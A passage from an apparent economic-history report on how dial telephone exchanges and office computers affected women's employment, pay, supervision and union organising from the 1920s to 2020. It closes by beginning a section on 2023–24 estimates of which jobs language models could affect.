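The Great Depression could have affected these results, because many cities changed to dial shortly before or during it. Operators and their neighbours lived through the same local slump, so it should not by itself create a difference between them. The results for later entrants were also similar whichever decade the city changed in. But Feigenbaum and Gross found that young women's employment fell after the change in cities where the Depression was worst and in those that relied heavily on manufacturing, which mostly employed men. Later entrants therefore did well only where other employers wanted to hire young women.

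Name changes at marriage could bias the results if the website's records over-represented some kinds of women. Families with many descendants or keen genealogists, for instance, are more likely to appear there. To correct for this, Feigenbaum and Gross gave more weight to the kinds of women the website under-represents. Operators in cities with dial were no more or less likely to appear in the linked records than those elsewhere. The results changed little when they looked only at women who stayed single or stayed married throughout, whom older methods could have followed. These checks cover only characteristics that the census recorded.

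The number of young women kept growing in the cities that switched to automatic exchanges, so their employment rate there probably did not hold up just because those without work had left. Some displaced operators did move to other cities, especially the older ones, but they can still be traced in the linked records.

The findings are strongest for white, American-born women in small and medium-sized cities before 1940. A separate comparison of larger cities, excluding New York, gave similar results. Because AT&T did not employ Black operators, the findings provide little evidence of how Black women would have fared after losing such jobs.

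### The national strike of 1947

In 1919 a walkout by New England's operators had stopped almost all telephone service in the region. In the early 1920s, unions set up by the company replaced the operators' independent ones. On 7 April 1947, the National Federation of Telephone Workers called the first nationwide telephone strike, the next major test of what operators could achieve by stopping work. Prairie Public (2022) describes the strike as the largest walkout of women in US history.

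According to a press caption from 12 April 1947 in the online archive Calisphere, the unions taking part in the strike had 340,000 members, including about 287,000 in the federation. Prairie Public puts the federation's membership at 630,000, which is hard to reconcile with the caption. On its first day, according to the caption, the strike stopped 80% of long-distance calls but less than a quarter of local service. About 18 million dial telephones were mostly unaffected.

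Supervisors and other managers took over as many of the remaining manual switchboards as they could and put emergency calls first, according to the Chronicle (Levin)'s *Telephone Strike in Full Swing* (1947), a New Zealand news report. Another New Zealand report, the Grey River Argus' *U.S. Phone Strikes Settled After Three Weeks' Stoppage* (1947), said that long-distance service had recovered to 40% of normal by early May and that automatic telephones had worked "almost perfectly" throughout the strike. By then, two unions outside the federation had settled separately, while the federation was still negotiating.

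Dial exchanges made strikes less disruptive to local calls. A business that mostly telephoned customers in its own city might hardly notice that the operators were on strike. Long-distance operators could still cause serious disruption, although the disruption eased as managers restored part of the service. Factors other than automation also affected whether operators won, as the failed strike of 1923 had shown.

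Changes in the operator workforce may have helped the unions in one respect. By 1940 operators were older and more likely to be married, and the calls they handled required more experience. Such workers are easier to organise and harder to replace than beginners who soon leave. But there were fewer operators per call, and a strike no longer cut off most telephones.

### The discrimination settlement of 1973

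Fifty years after AT&T began to adopt dial service, its workforce was still sharply segregated by sex. TIME's *Crossed Wires at Bell* notes that almost all operators were women and nearly all the better-paid skilled workers were men. The jobs maintaining the automatic equipment had therefore done little to help the women it replaced.

In 1970 AT&T was seeking approval from the Federal Communications Commission for a large rise in long-distance charges. That December the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, urged the regulator to refuse, on the grounds that AT&T discriminated against women and minorities in hiring and promotion, according to Talking History. This put pressure on AT&T by threatening its income, whereas operators had once done so by stopping calls.

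On 18 January 1973, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania approved a settlement under which AT&T paid $15 million to 13,000 women and 2,000 minority men, and gave immediate pay rises that Talking History puts at about $30 million. *The Bellwomen* (Stockford, 2004) puts the whole settlement lower, at $38 million. AT&T also agreed to open every job to both sexes and accepted hiring goals. The Communications Workers of America, the main telephone union, was not a party to the agreement and tried to join the case shortly afterwards.

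Opening technical jobs to women did not quickly change who did them. Some women told TIME that outdoor technical work would be too strenuous or uncomfortable. Men were more willing to apply for switchboard jobs, despite the lower pay. In the second quarter of 1973, AT&T hired 2,656 men as operators, filling 17% of the openings against a company goal of 10%. Those figures imply about 15,600 openings for operators in three months, more than half a century after AT&T's first dial telephones.

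## Office computers and the fall in typing and clerical jobs, 1950–2020

Secretaries, typists and bookkeepers did a wider range of tasks than telephone operators. A dial exchange took over most of an operator's work in one night, but office machines took over clerical tasks one at a time over half a century. Clerical employment in the United States almost tripled between 1950 and 1980, while computers were spreading. Typing jobs stopped growing in the 1970s and secretarial jobs fell mainly in the 1990s, but total clerical employment did not start to fall until after 2007.

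### Which tasks each machine took over

Bookkeeping machines, already common by 1950, combined a typewriter with an adding machine. The operator entered a payment on a customer's account card and the machine worked out the new balance. Nobody had to do the arithmetic or copying by hand, but somebody still had to decide which account a transaction belonged to. *Clerical Employment and Technological Change* (Hunt and Hunt, 1986) adjusted US census figures to make occupations comparable over time. By their count, the number of people operating bookkeeping and billing machines rose from 27,000 in 1950 to 67,000 in 1970, then fell to 37,000 in 1980 as computers took over the calculations.

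Tabulating machines sorted and added up data that clerks had punched as holes in cards. The number of people operating them almost tripled in the 1950s, to 27,000, but only 3,300 remained by 1980. The computers that replaced these machines also read punched cards, so employers needed more keypunch operators to type figures from paper forms onto cards. Keypunching later became data entry, in which the operator typed straight onto tape or disk. Employers also needed computer operators. The United States had 868 in 1950 and 392,000 in 1980, and by then just over half were women.

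Dictation machines let a manager record a letter for a typist to play back later, which removed most of the need for shorthand. In 1950 there were 2.3 secretaries for every stenographer, and in 1980 there were 44.

In 1964 IBM began to sell a typewriter that recorded keystrokes on magnetic tape. The typist could correct one line and let the machine retype the page. Word processors, which spread in the 1970s, added a screen where she could edit text before printing it. Both machines removed retyping and could store standard paragraphs for reuse in other letters. They also created work, such as formatting documents, looking after tapes and disks, and making changes that authors would once have thought too much trouble.

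Americans bought about 5,000 small computers in 1975 and 2.1 million in 1984, according to trade figures in Hunt and Hunt, although some went to homes. Accounting programs let a bookkeeper do without a special machine, so the job title "bookkeeping machine operator" disappeared faster than the work did. Personal computers also let managers type their own letters.

Email, which became common in offices in the 1990s, eliminated the need to type memos and address envelopes, and much of the need to file copies. With self-service software, employees enter their own expenses and book their own travel, and customers check their own accounts. Part of the work that employers once paid clerks to do has therefore moved to managers, other staff and customers, not to machines.

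### When the number of jobs peaked

The table gives Hunt and Hunt's census figures in thousands, with women's share in brackets.

| | 1950 | 1960 | 1970 | 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secretaries | 1,006 (95%) | 1,539 (97%) | 2,876 (98%) | 4,058 (99%) |
| Typists | – | 548 (95%) | 1,042 (94%) | 800 (95%) |
| Stenographers | 429 (96%) | 283 (96%) | 136 (94%) | 92 (91%) |
| Bookkeepers | 744 (77%) | 973 (83%) | 1,633 (82%) | 1,804 (91%) |
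| Keypunch operators | 75 (81%) | 169 (73%) | 290 (90%) | 382 (88%) |
| All clerical workers | 6,876 (61%) | 9,575 (68%) | 13,856 (74%) | 19,119 (78%) |
| Clerical share of all jobs | 12% | 15% | 18% | 20% |

The table leaves out the 1950 figure for typists because the adjusted number, about 61,000, is implausibly low. The census changed its list of occupations every ten years, and Hunt and Hunt had to estimate how many people each change moved between categories.

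Typing jobs fell by 23% between the 1970 and 1980 censuses. In the government's annual household survey, however, the number of typists stayed at a little over a million from 1972 to 1981, then fell to 942,000 in 1982. Hunt and Hunt think part of the 1982 fall came from a change in how the survey classified people who used word processors. The growth in typing jobs therefore ended during the 1970s, but the decline began later in the survey than in the census.

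The number of secretaries fell next, from 3.9 million in 1983 to 2.6 million in 2000, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and 99% were women in both years. Some of the fall may reflect new job titles such as "administrative assistant". By 2010 the Bureau counted fewer than 200,000 word processors and typists. Autor and Thompson found that the number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks fell by almost a third between 1980 and 2018. Data-entry jobs were still growing in the 1990s but declined after 2000, as scanners and online forms replaced much of the typing.

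For a long time, other clerical jobs grew enough to hide these losses. The number of receptionists rose from 78,000 in 1950 to 537,000 in 1980. Total employment in office and administrative support reached about 19.5 million in 2007, just before the financial crisis, but had fallen to 16.4 million by January 2026.

The 1980 census total includes cashiers, counter clerks and teachers' aides, whom the Bureau now counts in other categories, so it is not directly comparable with the 2026 total. Without them, there were about 16.9 million clerical workers in 1980, including 13.1 million women. The total has changed little since then, but the number of women has fallen by about 1.5 million and the number of men has risen by about 1 million. These changes are approximate because small differences in definition remain.

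Clerical work has become a much less important source of jobs for women. It employed about 27% of working women in 1950, more than 35% in 1980 and 15% in 2025. In 1980 it employed only 7.6% of working men.

### More paperwork and less typing per document

Clerical jobs could grow while machines saved labour because offices produced more documents and revised them more often. Suppose a typist needs 60 minutes to type a report. On an ordinary typewriter, one round of corrections means typing it again, so the report takes 120 minutes. On a word processor, a round of corrections takes 15 minutes, so the report takes 75. But if authors ask for five rounds, it takes 135 minutes, more than before. The saving also disappears if authors still ask for one round but the office produces 60% more reports.

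Nobody kept national figures on the number of documents or drafts, so the two effects have to come from indirect evidence. Hunt and Hunt used the clerical share of each industry's workforce in a chapter published as the National Research Council's *Recent Trends in Clerical Employment* (1987). They started from a simple identity:

**Clerical jobs in an industry = all jobs in the industry × clerical share of those jobs**

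If office machines save more labour than extra paperwork adds, the clerical share should fall. Between 1972 and 1982 the United States added 4.12 million clerical jobs, which Hunt and Hunt divided as follows:

- 3.03 million came from the growth of the economy as a whole
- 625,000 came from faster growth in industries that employ many clerks, such as banking
- 466,000 came from a rise in the clerical share within industries.

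Across the economy, demand for clerical work grew slightly faster than the labour savings. But in finance, probably the heaviest user of office computers, the clerical share fell, which on its own would have removed 138,000 jobs. The industry grew so fast that it still added 743,000.

The clerical share of jobs also falls when firms hire more managers, so a decline does not prove that computers were the cause. In finance, investment per employee grew about five times as fast as the average for private business after 1967, yet output per hour grew more slowly than average. Hunt and Hunt suggest that firms may have bought computers mainly to provide better information and new services, and that official statistics measure such improvements badly.

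### What forecasters expected

Between about 1978 and 1986, cheap microprocessors led many people to predict large job losses in offices. According to Science for the People's *Workers Face Office Automation*, the German electronics firm Siemens estimated that 40% of office work would be suitable for automation, which is not the same as predicting that 40% of office jobs would be lost. Two British trade unionists, Clive Jenkins and Barrie Sherman, went further and predicted that computers could push unemployment in Britain to 25% by 1990. The actual rate that year was about 7%.

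In January 1979 Britain's Equal Opportunities Commission, the official body for equality between the sexes, gave the research firm Communications Studies and Planning a year's funding for a more detailed study of how the new machines would affect office staff (*Reports and Working Papers*, 1981). In July 1982 the MP Joan Lestor told Parliament that the commission estimated 170,000 office jobs would disappear by 1990 (Hansard, 1982).

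It was reasonable to expect job losses. British employers had invested about £5,000 in equipment for each factory worker but only £500 for each office worker, according to *The job impact of information technology in the office*, which seems to describe the same project. Office productivity had hardly grown, and equipment was becoming cheaper. But nobody could check the estimate directly. In 1980 the government told Parliament that it collected no figures on jobs lost or gained through new technology (Hansard, 1980). Counting office jobs in 1990 would not test the estimate either, because the count would include jobs created by economic growth.

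American forecasters disagreed about whether the number of clerical jobs would rise or fall. The economists Wassily Leontief and Faye Duchin expected it to fall within a decade. David Roessner and colleagues predicted the same for banking and insurance. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expected clerical jobs to grow by 26.5% between 1982 and 1995, slightly more slowly than total employment.

In *Computer Chips and Paper Clips* (1986), a report on technology and women's employment, a National Research Council panel took a middle position, expecting clerical jobs to keep growing, but more slowly, while some occupations shrank. In its "most plausible worst case", clerical jobs would grow by 2 million, or 10.5%, between 1982 and 1995, compared with 22% for all employment.

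That worst case came closest to what happened. The Bureau counted 16.4 million administrative support workers in 1983 and 18.7 million in 2000, a rise of 14%. Leontief and Duchin had wrongly expected a fall, and the Bureau's own forecast was much too high.

### Why the forecasts were wrong

Leontief and Duchin assumed that word processors would raise the output of typists and secretaries by 500%. In a 1987 chapter, Hunt and Hunt traced this figure to an anonymous trade journal article that was five times as optimistic as the other articles Leontief and Duchin cited. Leontief and Duchin also assumed that demand for office work would stay the same even if its cost fell sharply, and they explicitly left out extra redrafting.

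New machines also reached offices more slowly than press reports suggested. A 1983 survey by the electronics company Honeywell covered 1,264 secretaries in large, information-intensive workplaces, where office automation should have been most advanced. Fewer than a quarter had a word processor, a personal computer or even a typewriter with an electronic memory at their desks. Only about 15% said their office had equipment such as electronic mail or computerised filing.

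Many machines cost more than they saved in wages. The Butler Cox Foundation, a British research group that advised companies on computing, pointed out in December 1977 that typists and secretaries accounted for only a small part of office costs, so doubling their speed would save an employer little. The market research firm International Data Corporation later estimated that direct labour savings over five years usually covered no more than half the cost of installing a system. Firms that bought one anyway often wanted better or faster information, so they had less reason to cut staff.

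The optimists made mistakes too. Hunt and Hunt wrote that the number of secretaries would "definitely increase", because secretaries had many skills and automating one would leave the rest of the job intact. Their argument was sensible and fits the years up to the mid-1980s, but they considered only what a machine could do in a secretary's place. Once managers typed, filed and sent their own messages, one secretary could support many more of them, even though no machine could do her whole job.

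The National Research Council panel estimated the total well but underestimated how fast offices would connect their computers. It correctly predicted that most people would still enter data by keyboard ten years later. It also expected employers to use much of the new technology to improve products and services, and warned that clerical jobs would suffer if they used it to cut costs instead.

### Did computers raise the demand for women workers?

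Women's employment continued to rise while typing and secretarial jobs declined. This was partly because better education, smaller families and laws against discrimination led more women to seek paid work. Economists have also studied whether computers increased employers' demand for women.

Osterman (1986), in *The Impact of Computers on the Employment of Clerks and Managers*, used a national survey of computer installations to compare industries. He expected computers to replace some clerks but also to create work by lowering costs and leading firms to reorganise. He found that computers reduced the employment of both clerks and managers overall between 1972 and 1978, although some of the jobs came back a few years after the computers arrived. These reductions are relative to what industries would have employed without the extra computing power, so they are compatible with the rise in clerical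 employment during the same decade. His data predate the personal computer and do not show what happened to women separately.

Weinberg (2000), in *Computer Use and the Demand for Female Workers*, argued that computers make physical strength less important at work, which would favour women even if they were no better than men at using computers. He combined two sets of US household survey data covering 1975 to 1993, one on employment and the other on computer use at work, and compared the growth of women's employment across combinations of industry and occupation. He estimated that increases in computer use could account for more than half of the growth in demand for women workers.

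The estimate is at the high end of what the evidence supports because it relies on an association between computers and women's employment, and employers may have introduced computers fastest in jobs that women were already entering for other reasons. It also covers total demand for women workers, so it is consistent with large job losses among typists.

Black and Spitz-Oener (2010), in *Explaining Women's Success*, used data on the tasks West German men and women did at work between 1979 and 1999. They distinguished routine tasks, which follow set rules, from analytic tasks such as planning and interactive tasks such as advising customers. Routine tasks declined steeply in women's work but changed little in men's, and women's work gained more analytic and interactive tasks than men's did.

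According to Black and Spitz-Oener, these changes explain a substantial part of the narrowing of the pay gap between West German women and men, and were due at least partly to technology. They compare all the women in work at each date, so the average could have risen because the mix of workers changed, as with bookkeepers' wages, even if no typist moved to better work.

Beaudry and Lewis (2012), in *Do Male-Female Wage Differentials Reflect Differences in the Return to Skill?*, compared American cities between 1980 and 2000 to test whether computers raised the price of skills that both women and educated workers tend to have. If so, the pay gap between the sexes should have narrowed most where the extra pay for education grew most, and they found that it did. This supports the view that changes in the value of skills helped women's pay, although cities that attracted many educated workers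 may have differed in other ways.

### Women with and without degrees

Rising demand for workers did not benefit all women equally. Women have earned more than half of American bachelor's degrees since the early 1980s, and many graduates who might once have become secretaries went into professions such as accounting, medicine and management. Clerical work had been one of the better-paid options for women without degrees, and it was shrinking as a share of all jobs.

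David Autor and David Dorn studied this decline of mid-skill work in *The Growth of Low-Skill Service Jobs and the Polarization of the US Labor Market* (2013). They compared 722 local labour markets between 1980 and 2005. Areas that began with more routine jobs, in offices and factories, later adopted more computers per worker. In those areas, workers without a college education shifted more strongly from routine jobs into services such as catering, cleaning and personal care. Nationally, the share of working hours in these service jobs rose by about 30%.

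Autor and Dorn argue that computers could do routine clerical calculations but could not clean a room or look after a child. Employment therefore grew at the top and bottom of the pay scale and shrank in the middle. Their study tracked places rather than individual workers, so it does not show that any particular secretary became a care worker. The decline in routine jobs also includes factory work, much of it done by men.

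After dial exchanges arrived, a young woman's age affected whether she found one of the better alternative jobs. For that generation's daughters and granddaughters, finding a better job more often depended on having a degree.

### What is known about the women who lost their jobs

Much less is known about the typists and secretaries whose jobs disappeared than about the telephone operators. In 1986 the National Research Council panel complained that statistics on technology were not linked to statistics on workers, and it asked for research that followed both workers and jobs over time. The panel expected only limited, temporary unemployment, but it had no records of what happened to displaced clerical workers.

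The decline was slow enough to suggest that many jobs disappeared without dismissals. The number of secretaries fell by an average of about 2.4% a year between 1983 and 2000. More secretaries than that would normally retire or leave each year, so employers as a whole could have made the reduction by not replacing some of those who left. Individual firms may still have made sudden cuts, and a woman who left for family reasons might have found no secretarial job when she wanted to return.

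The panel thought that women with little education, and those in the regions where the most jobs disappeared, would need the most help. Many would have to pay for retraining out of low wages, and those with children or a working husband could not easily move to another city. Minority women were at particular risk because they worked in a narrower range of clerical jobs. According to Hunt and Hunt, Black women were 16% of the women in data entry in 1980 but only 7% of the women who were bank tellers. They were also under-represented among secretaries. Hunt and Hunt considered back-office jobs such as data entry the easiest to automate, because the work was routine and involved little customer contact.

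## Pay, supervision and union organising in automated offices, 1950–2000

American clerical employment grew rapidly up to 1980, which should have helped clerks win higher pay, but their work remained poorly paid and few of them belonged to a union. This may be partly because employers reorganised offices around new machines. Typists in a central pool were easier to replace than a manager's private secretary, and their output was easier to measure.

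### From private secretary to word-processing centre

A private secretary usually worked for one manager. She took his dictation, typed his letters, answered his telephone and kept his files, and he judged her work. In a typing pool, typists sat together in one room and worked for many managers, and a supervisor divided the drafts and recorded dictation among them. Large companies had typing pools decades before computers. In the 1970s employers rebuilt them around word processors and called them word-processing centres.

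Companies split the private secretary's job in two mainly because word-processing machines were expensive. According to the first part of *Word Processing* (1977), a report in EDP Analyzer, a newsletter for managers of company computers, a private secretary spent only about a fifth of her time typing. A machine on her desk would have stood idle for most of the day. Under the new arrangement, "correspondence secretaries" typed all day in a central office, while "administrative secretaries" stayed near the managers and did everything else, often for several of them.

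The Federal Aviation Administration opened a centre at its office near Los Angeles in June 1976. The second part of EDP Analyzer's *Word Processing* (1977) describes how a routine document went through it:

1. A staff member chose one of about 200 standard documents from a manual, in which each blank space had a number.
2. He telephoned the dictation system, named the document and dictated the words for each blank.
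3. A typist in the centre called up the document on her screen and filled in the blanks.
4. She sent it to a queue for the printer, where urgent documents moved to the front.
5. An editor checked the finished work.

Six typists, two of them men, worked there under a supervisor. They might never meet the people whose letters they typed.

Centres let companies employ fewer secretaries for each person they served. Before the retailer Jewel opened one at its Chicago headquarters in 1973, it had 34 secretaries for 83 managers and other staff who wrote documents. Four years later, 34 people, including the supervisors, served 110. Many of Jewel's secretaries disliked the plan, and the company offered transfers to those who wanted to keep working for one manager.

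Conditions varied a good deal. According to the people in charge at Coast Federal Savings in Los Angeles, the typists took turns at different kinds of work and delivered the documents themselves, and hardly anyone left except to run a centre elsewhere. An operator in Evanston, Illinois, told the magazine Business Automation in the early 1970s that she worked beside noisy machines, facing a wall, for the lowest salary in the office, and that two-thirds of the word-processing staff had left within a year.

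### Counting lines and keystrokes

A supervisor who did not know the managers or their business had to judge typists in some other way, such as by counting the pages or lines each one finished. Line counts make typists with difficult documents look slow, because a line of figures in a table takes longer to type than a line of an ordinary letter. Counting keystrokes partly solves this problem. Mechanical keystroke counters for typewriters existed before 1913, according to *Electronic monitoring in the workplace*, but computers could also record errors and working time, without anyone reading a dial.

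The Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, studied the computer monitoring of office workers in 1987. Its report, *Using Computers To Monitor Office Work*, describes the monitoring of data-entry staff at a Department of Agriculture finance centre. The computer recorded each worker's time on the machine, keystrokes per hour and errors. Supervisors got daily, weekly and monthly reports, but workers saw their own figures only once a month.

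Nobody knew how many people worked like this. The privacy scholar Alan Westin surveyed 110 organisations in 1982–84 and found that 80–90% collected figures on at least some individual workers. About three-quarters of those used the figures to judge individuals, for example when deciding on pay or promotion. But in a survey of 45 large New York firms, only eight used figures this way. The agency estimated that employers evaluated 4 to 6 million clerical workers in this way. It seems to have applied Westin's estimate for clerks who used computer terminals, 20–35%, to all clerks, so the true number was probably lower.

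Monitoring changed supervision most when the computer also set the pace. Some systems sent telephone operators a new call every 30 seconds. Others set whom debt collectors rang, when, and for how long, which the collectors had previously decided themselves. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Automation of America's Offices, 1985-2000* (1985) concluded that heavy work did most harm when workers had little control over it. Workers could welcome monitoring figures if they used them to check their own progress. The agency also warned that a supervisor who relied on a screen might not notice that a worker was ill or had trouble at home.

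### Promotion routes

EDP Analyzer reported that a private secretary generally had no career path of her own and moved when her manager did. Centres could improve on this. Jewel introduced four grades, with the same pay scale for both kinds of secretary, and a typist could hope to become a supervisor. But a centre needed only one or two supervisors, and typing fragments of other people's work taught her little about the rest of the business.

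In insurance, automation began to eliminate mid-level jobs soon after women had gained access to them. A clerk could become a rater, who calculates premiums, and then an underwriter, who decides which risks to accept. The Office of Technology Assessment cites researchers who found that before the early 1970s this route worked well only for men. Pressure for equal opportunities opened it to women during the 1970s, but insurers then automated rating and routine underwriting.

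Employers in many industries were also hiring more managers directly from colleges and business schools. A clerk with standard computer skills could move easily to a similar job at another firm, but promotion increasingly required qualifications that she had to pay for herself. Some clerks still moved up. A government study of people who changed occupation in 1983 found that a fairly high proportion of the women who had recently moved into management or sales had been clerical workers.

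### Did office work lose its skill?

Harry Braverman, a metalworker who became a publisher, gave the best-known explanation of these changes in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). He argued that employers increase their control by separating the planning of work from its execution. Managers study what skilled workers know, build it into procedures or machines, and divide what is left into simple tasks. Because those tasks need little training, the employer can pay less and replace anyone who objects. Braverman thought offices were following factories in this process, which later writers called deskilling.

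For *The Electronic Sweatshop* (1988), the journalist Barbara Garson interviewed people such as airline reservation agents and social workers. She described how employers used computers to script, time or standardise decisions that workers had once made themselves. Her interviews show how such work felt to the people doing it, but not how common it was.

Some figures from banks support Braverman. Science for the People cites a federal study from the 1960s in which 70% of the new automated jobs at one large bank were in low grades. At another bank, the average pay of certain clerks fell by 22% after automation. Each figure comes from a single bank, and average pay could have fallen because the bank hired new clerks at lower pay, not only because it cut wages.

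Computers could also recombine tasks that had been divided among many workers. At one bank studied by the Office of Technology Assessment, it had taken 14 workers, 23 steps and three days to issue an international letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay a seller abroad. The bank then gave each worker a terminal and a group of customers, for whom she carried out every step herself. Her work was more varied and she understood more of it, although the computer could still monitor her.

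Secretaries could gain or lose tasks depending on how their employers used the machines. At a Wall Street law firm, secretaries lost their typing to a word-processing pool and their legal tasks to paralegals. They still handled telephone calls and emergencies and pushed urgent documents through the system, usually for more than one lawyer. The legal tasks moved mainly because the firm could bill clients for a paralegal's time, while a secretary's time counted as overhead, and software had little to do with the change.

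At a major bank, by contrast, secretaries who got personal computers stopped sending work to the typing pool and began to use databases and statistical programs. They took over some work that professionals had done. They enjoyed this work and wanted to keep it, even though they also had more typing to do.

Experienced secretaries often spoke well of the new machines. Pat Kennedy, a secretary for 36 years, told The Christian Science Monitor in 1989 that word processing was the biggest change she had seen and that "we can do so much more today". The Los Angeles Times' *Memo Pads Give Way to Modems* (1994) reported that secretaries were moving into bigger jobs but that openings in the steno pool were dwindling. Interviews with women who still had good jobs miss those who had left.

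Braverman's account fits data entry better than secretarial work. It also allows for too few outcomes, since bookkeepers' average pay rose. But more skilled work did not always bring higher pay. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that secretaries' tasks could change while their job titles and salaries stayed the same. An employer had little reason to offer a raise to a secretary who could not credibly threaten to leave, and without a union she had to ask for one alone.

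### 9to5 and the campaign against monitoring

Karen Nussbaum and Ellen Cassedy started a newsletter for Boston office workers in the early 1970s. Within a year it had led to an organisation called 9to5, which the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) dates to 1972. The organisers wanted a union, but several of the larger unions treated them with much the same prejudice they met at work, according to Wayne State University, which holds the union's records. SEIU was more receptive, and it and the organisers set up Local 925 in Boston in 1975 and expanded it into a national body, District 925, in 1981.

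Wayne State University's *Victories* lists some of the results:

- In 1983, telephone answering-service operators in Boston won a better contract after a nine-month strike.
- In 1992, staff at the University of Cincinnati got a contract after striking for three days.
- In 1994, a ten-year campaign at the University of Washington ended in a contract with full bargaining rights.
- In 1998, professional staff at Cleveland State University voted for the union by a wide margin.

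Three of these four were at universities, as were the campaigns best documented in the Reuther Library's *SEIU District 925 Collection*. Organising was apparently harder in banks and insurance companies, where computers had changed clerical work most.

9to5 also campaigned against monitoring. In *A Union Viewpoint*, a speech to labour arbitrators, Nussbaum (1988) described an airline worker whose employer allowed 12 minutes for toilet breaks and disciplined her for exceeding the limit by two minutes. Nussbaum also cited a Massachusetts survey of more than 700 monitored office workers, in which 62% had not known about the monitoring before they took the job and 80% said it made their work more stressful. A campaigning group ran the survey, so people with complaints may have been more likely to answer.

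Unions won some limits on monitoring in individual workplaces. In Cleveland, the telephone company Ohio Bell agreed to stop secret monitoring and to use its figures on customer-service staff only for the group as a whole. Arbitrators helped unions less. One ruled against Southwest Airlines in a case over timing toilet breaks by computer, but did not object to the timing itself. The airline lost only because it had skipped the warnings that its contract required before a harsher penalty.

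The campaign also covered health, because screen workers reported frequent eye trouble. The Office of Technology Assessment thought better equipment and job design could reduce the risks, but in 1985 it still considered it an open question whether the new office technology caused more illness. Suffolk County, New York, passed a law on screen work in 1988 that covered matters such as breaks and eye tests, but a state court struck it down the next year.

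### The Yale strike of 1984–85

The best-known clerical strike of the period, at Yale University, was mainly about pay. In May 1983, Yale's clerical and technical staff voted to join Local 34 of the hotel and restaurant workers' union, by a majority of 39 out of about 2,500 votes. The staff, more than four-fifths of whom were women, earned an average of about $13,400 a year. The union pointed out that Yale paid its mostly male truck drivers around $5,000 more.

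The strike by Yale's clerical staff began on 26 September 1984 and lasted ten weeks. Most of the university's dining, cleaning and maintenance workers, who had their own union, refused to cross the picket lines. Dining halls closed, and Yale had to give students money to eat elsewhere. The clerical staff went back to work in December without a contract but threatened to walk out again. In January 1985 Yale agreed to raises averaging about 35% over about three and a half years.

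Yale could have kept much of its typing going with temporary staff, but the other union's cooks and janitors were harder to replace, and their support made the strike far more disruptive. The New England telephone operators had benefited from similar support in 1919.

### Equal pay for different jobs

The comparison with truck drivers was a comparable-worth claim. Supporters of comparable worth wanted employers to pay the same for different jobs that a formal evaluation rated equal in value. Laws on equal pay for equal work help a typist only if a man doing much the same job earns more, and there may be no such man in an occupation that is almost entirely female.

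Washington State provided the main test. In 1974 it hired a consultant, Norman Willis, to score state jobs on knowledge and skills, mental demands, accountability and working conditions. A senior clerical supervisor scored 305 points and earned an average of $794 a month, while a delivery truck driver scored 94 points and earned $792. Across the jobs in the study, those held mainly by women paid about 20% less than men's jobs with similar scores, so women in those jobs needed a raise of about 25% to catch up.

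The state did little about the findings, and the public employees' union AFSCME sued. The union won in 1983, but an appeal court reversed the decision in 1985 because the law did not stop an employer from paying market rates. The state still settled at the end of that year, agreeing to spend about $100 million on raises for some 35,000 employees and to close the gap by 1992.

Minnesota raised pay without a lawsuit. Under a 1982 law, about 8,500 state employees, including the clerical workers, received raises averaging roughly $2,200 a year.

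Point scores depend on judgement, because someone has to decide how much a year of training should count against heavy lifting. Opponents of comparable worth argued that only the market could settle such questions, while supporters replied that market wages already reflected decades of discrimination. The American courts mostly sided with the opponents, so comparable worth made little progress in private firms. It succeeded mainly in the public sector, where unions could put pressure on elected politicians.

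### Technology agreements in Britain

British unions tried to negotiate over the machines before employers installed them. In 1979 the Trades Union Congress (TUC), to which most British unions belonged, published a checklist for "new technology agreements". The TUC wanted employers to introduce equipment only with the union's consent, avoid redundancies, retrain staff and share the gains through shorter hours or better pay. It also opposed using computer records to measure individual performance.

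British unions had signed a couple of hundred agreements on new technology by the mid-1980s, many of them for office staff. These commonly included promises to consult and rules on screen work, but firm guarantees of jobs or a shorter working week were much rarer. High unemployment had weakened the unions by then, and many employers brought in computers without any agreement. Clerical unions had more members in Britain than in the United States, which helped them get consulted about new equipment, though they could seldom block it.

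Some of the health rules later became law. A 1990 European directive required employers to assess screen workstations, allow breaks or changes of activity, and offer eye tests. Nussbaum said in 1988 that the abuses she described were rare in Europe because contracts, laws or workplace customs prevented them.

### Moving data entry elsewhere

Most secretaries had to be near the people they worked for, but data-entry clerks could work in another country, because an employer could fly paper forms there and receive the data by tape or satellite. In the early 1980s American Airlines moved its data entry for used tickets from Tulsa, Oklahoma, to Barbados, where wages were much lower. Other firms sent routine paperwork from city centres to suburbs and small towns.

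The work could be done just as fast overseas. The International Labour Organization's *World Employment Report 2001* mentions an American company whose staff in Barbados averaged 13,000 keystrokes an hour with 99.98% accuracy, or fewer than three errors an hour. Counting keystrokes let a manager in the United States compare the American and Barbadian workforces without visiting either.

Clerks who went on strike or asked for more pay now had to consider that their employer might move the work elsewhere. This risk mattered most in data entry, where the tasks were standard and the workers already had the least power. It was much less of a threat to receptionists, or to secretaries who knew their managers' business.

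### How much was due to automation?

Clerical workers were in a weak position before office computers spread. The Reuther Library describes them as among the lowest-paid and least unionised American workers, and the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Electronic Supervisor* says the vast majority of US office workers had no union. Insurance companies kept women out of better jobs before automating those jobs. In 1974, when few offices had word processors, Washington State paid its clerical supervisor the same as a truck driver, so the machines can hardly explain the supervisor's low pay.

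Pay could also rise without any change in technology. Yale's staff went back to the same equipment with large raises, which they won because they had organised and other workers had supported them. Low union coverage and sex discrimination therefore probably explain more of the low pay than automation does, at least until the 1980s. But the evidence comes from a few public employers and one rich university, and nobody has measured each factor's effect across all offices.

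Automation's clearest effect was to make it easier for an employer to do without a particular worker. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, electronic monitoring was easiest to use where training was short, labour was plentiful and the employer could tolerate high turnover. Clerks in such jobs would have had little bargaining power anyway, but standard tasks and keystroke counts made them still easier to replace, and in data entry the employer could move the whole job abroad. A union could win them better pay and conditions, but British experience suggests that even a recognised union could rarely prevent a fall in the number of clerks an employer needed.

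## The first estimates of exposure to language models, 2023–2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a language model, in November 2022. Within two years, researchers at OpenAI, the International Labour Organization (ILO), the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the Pew Research Center had estimated which jobs such software could affect. Those who compared the sexes mostly found that women were more exposed than men. Like Siemens's estimate for office work in the late 1970s, these figures are estimates of what a machine could do, not forecasts of job losses.

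### How a task list becomes a score

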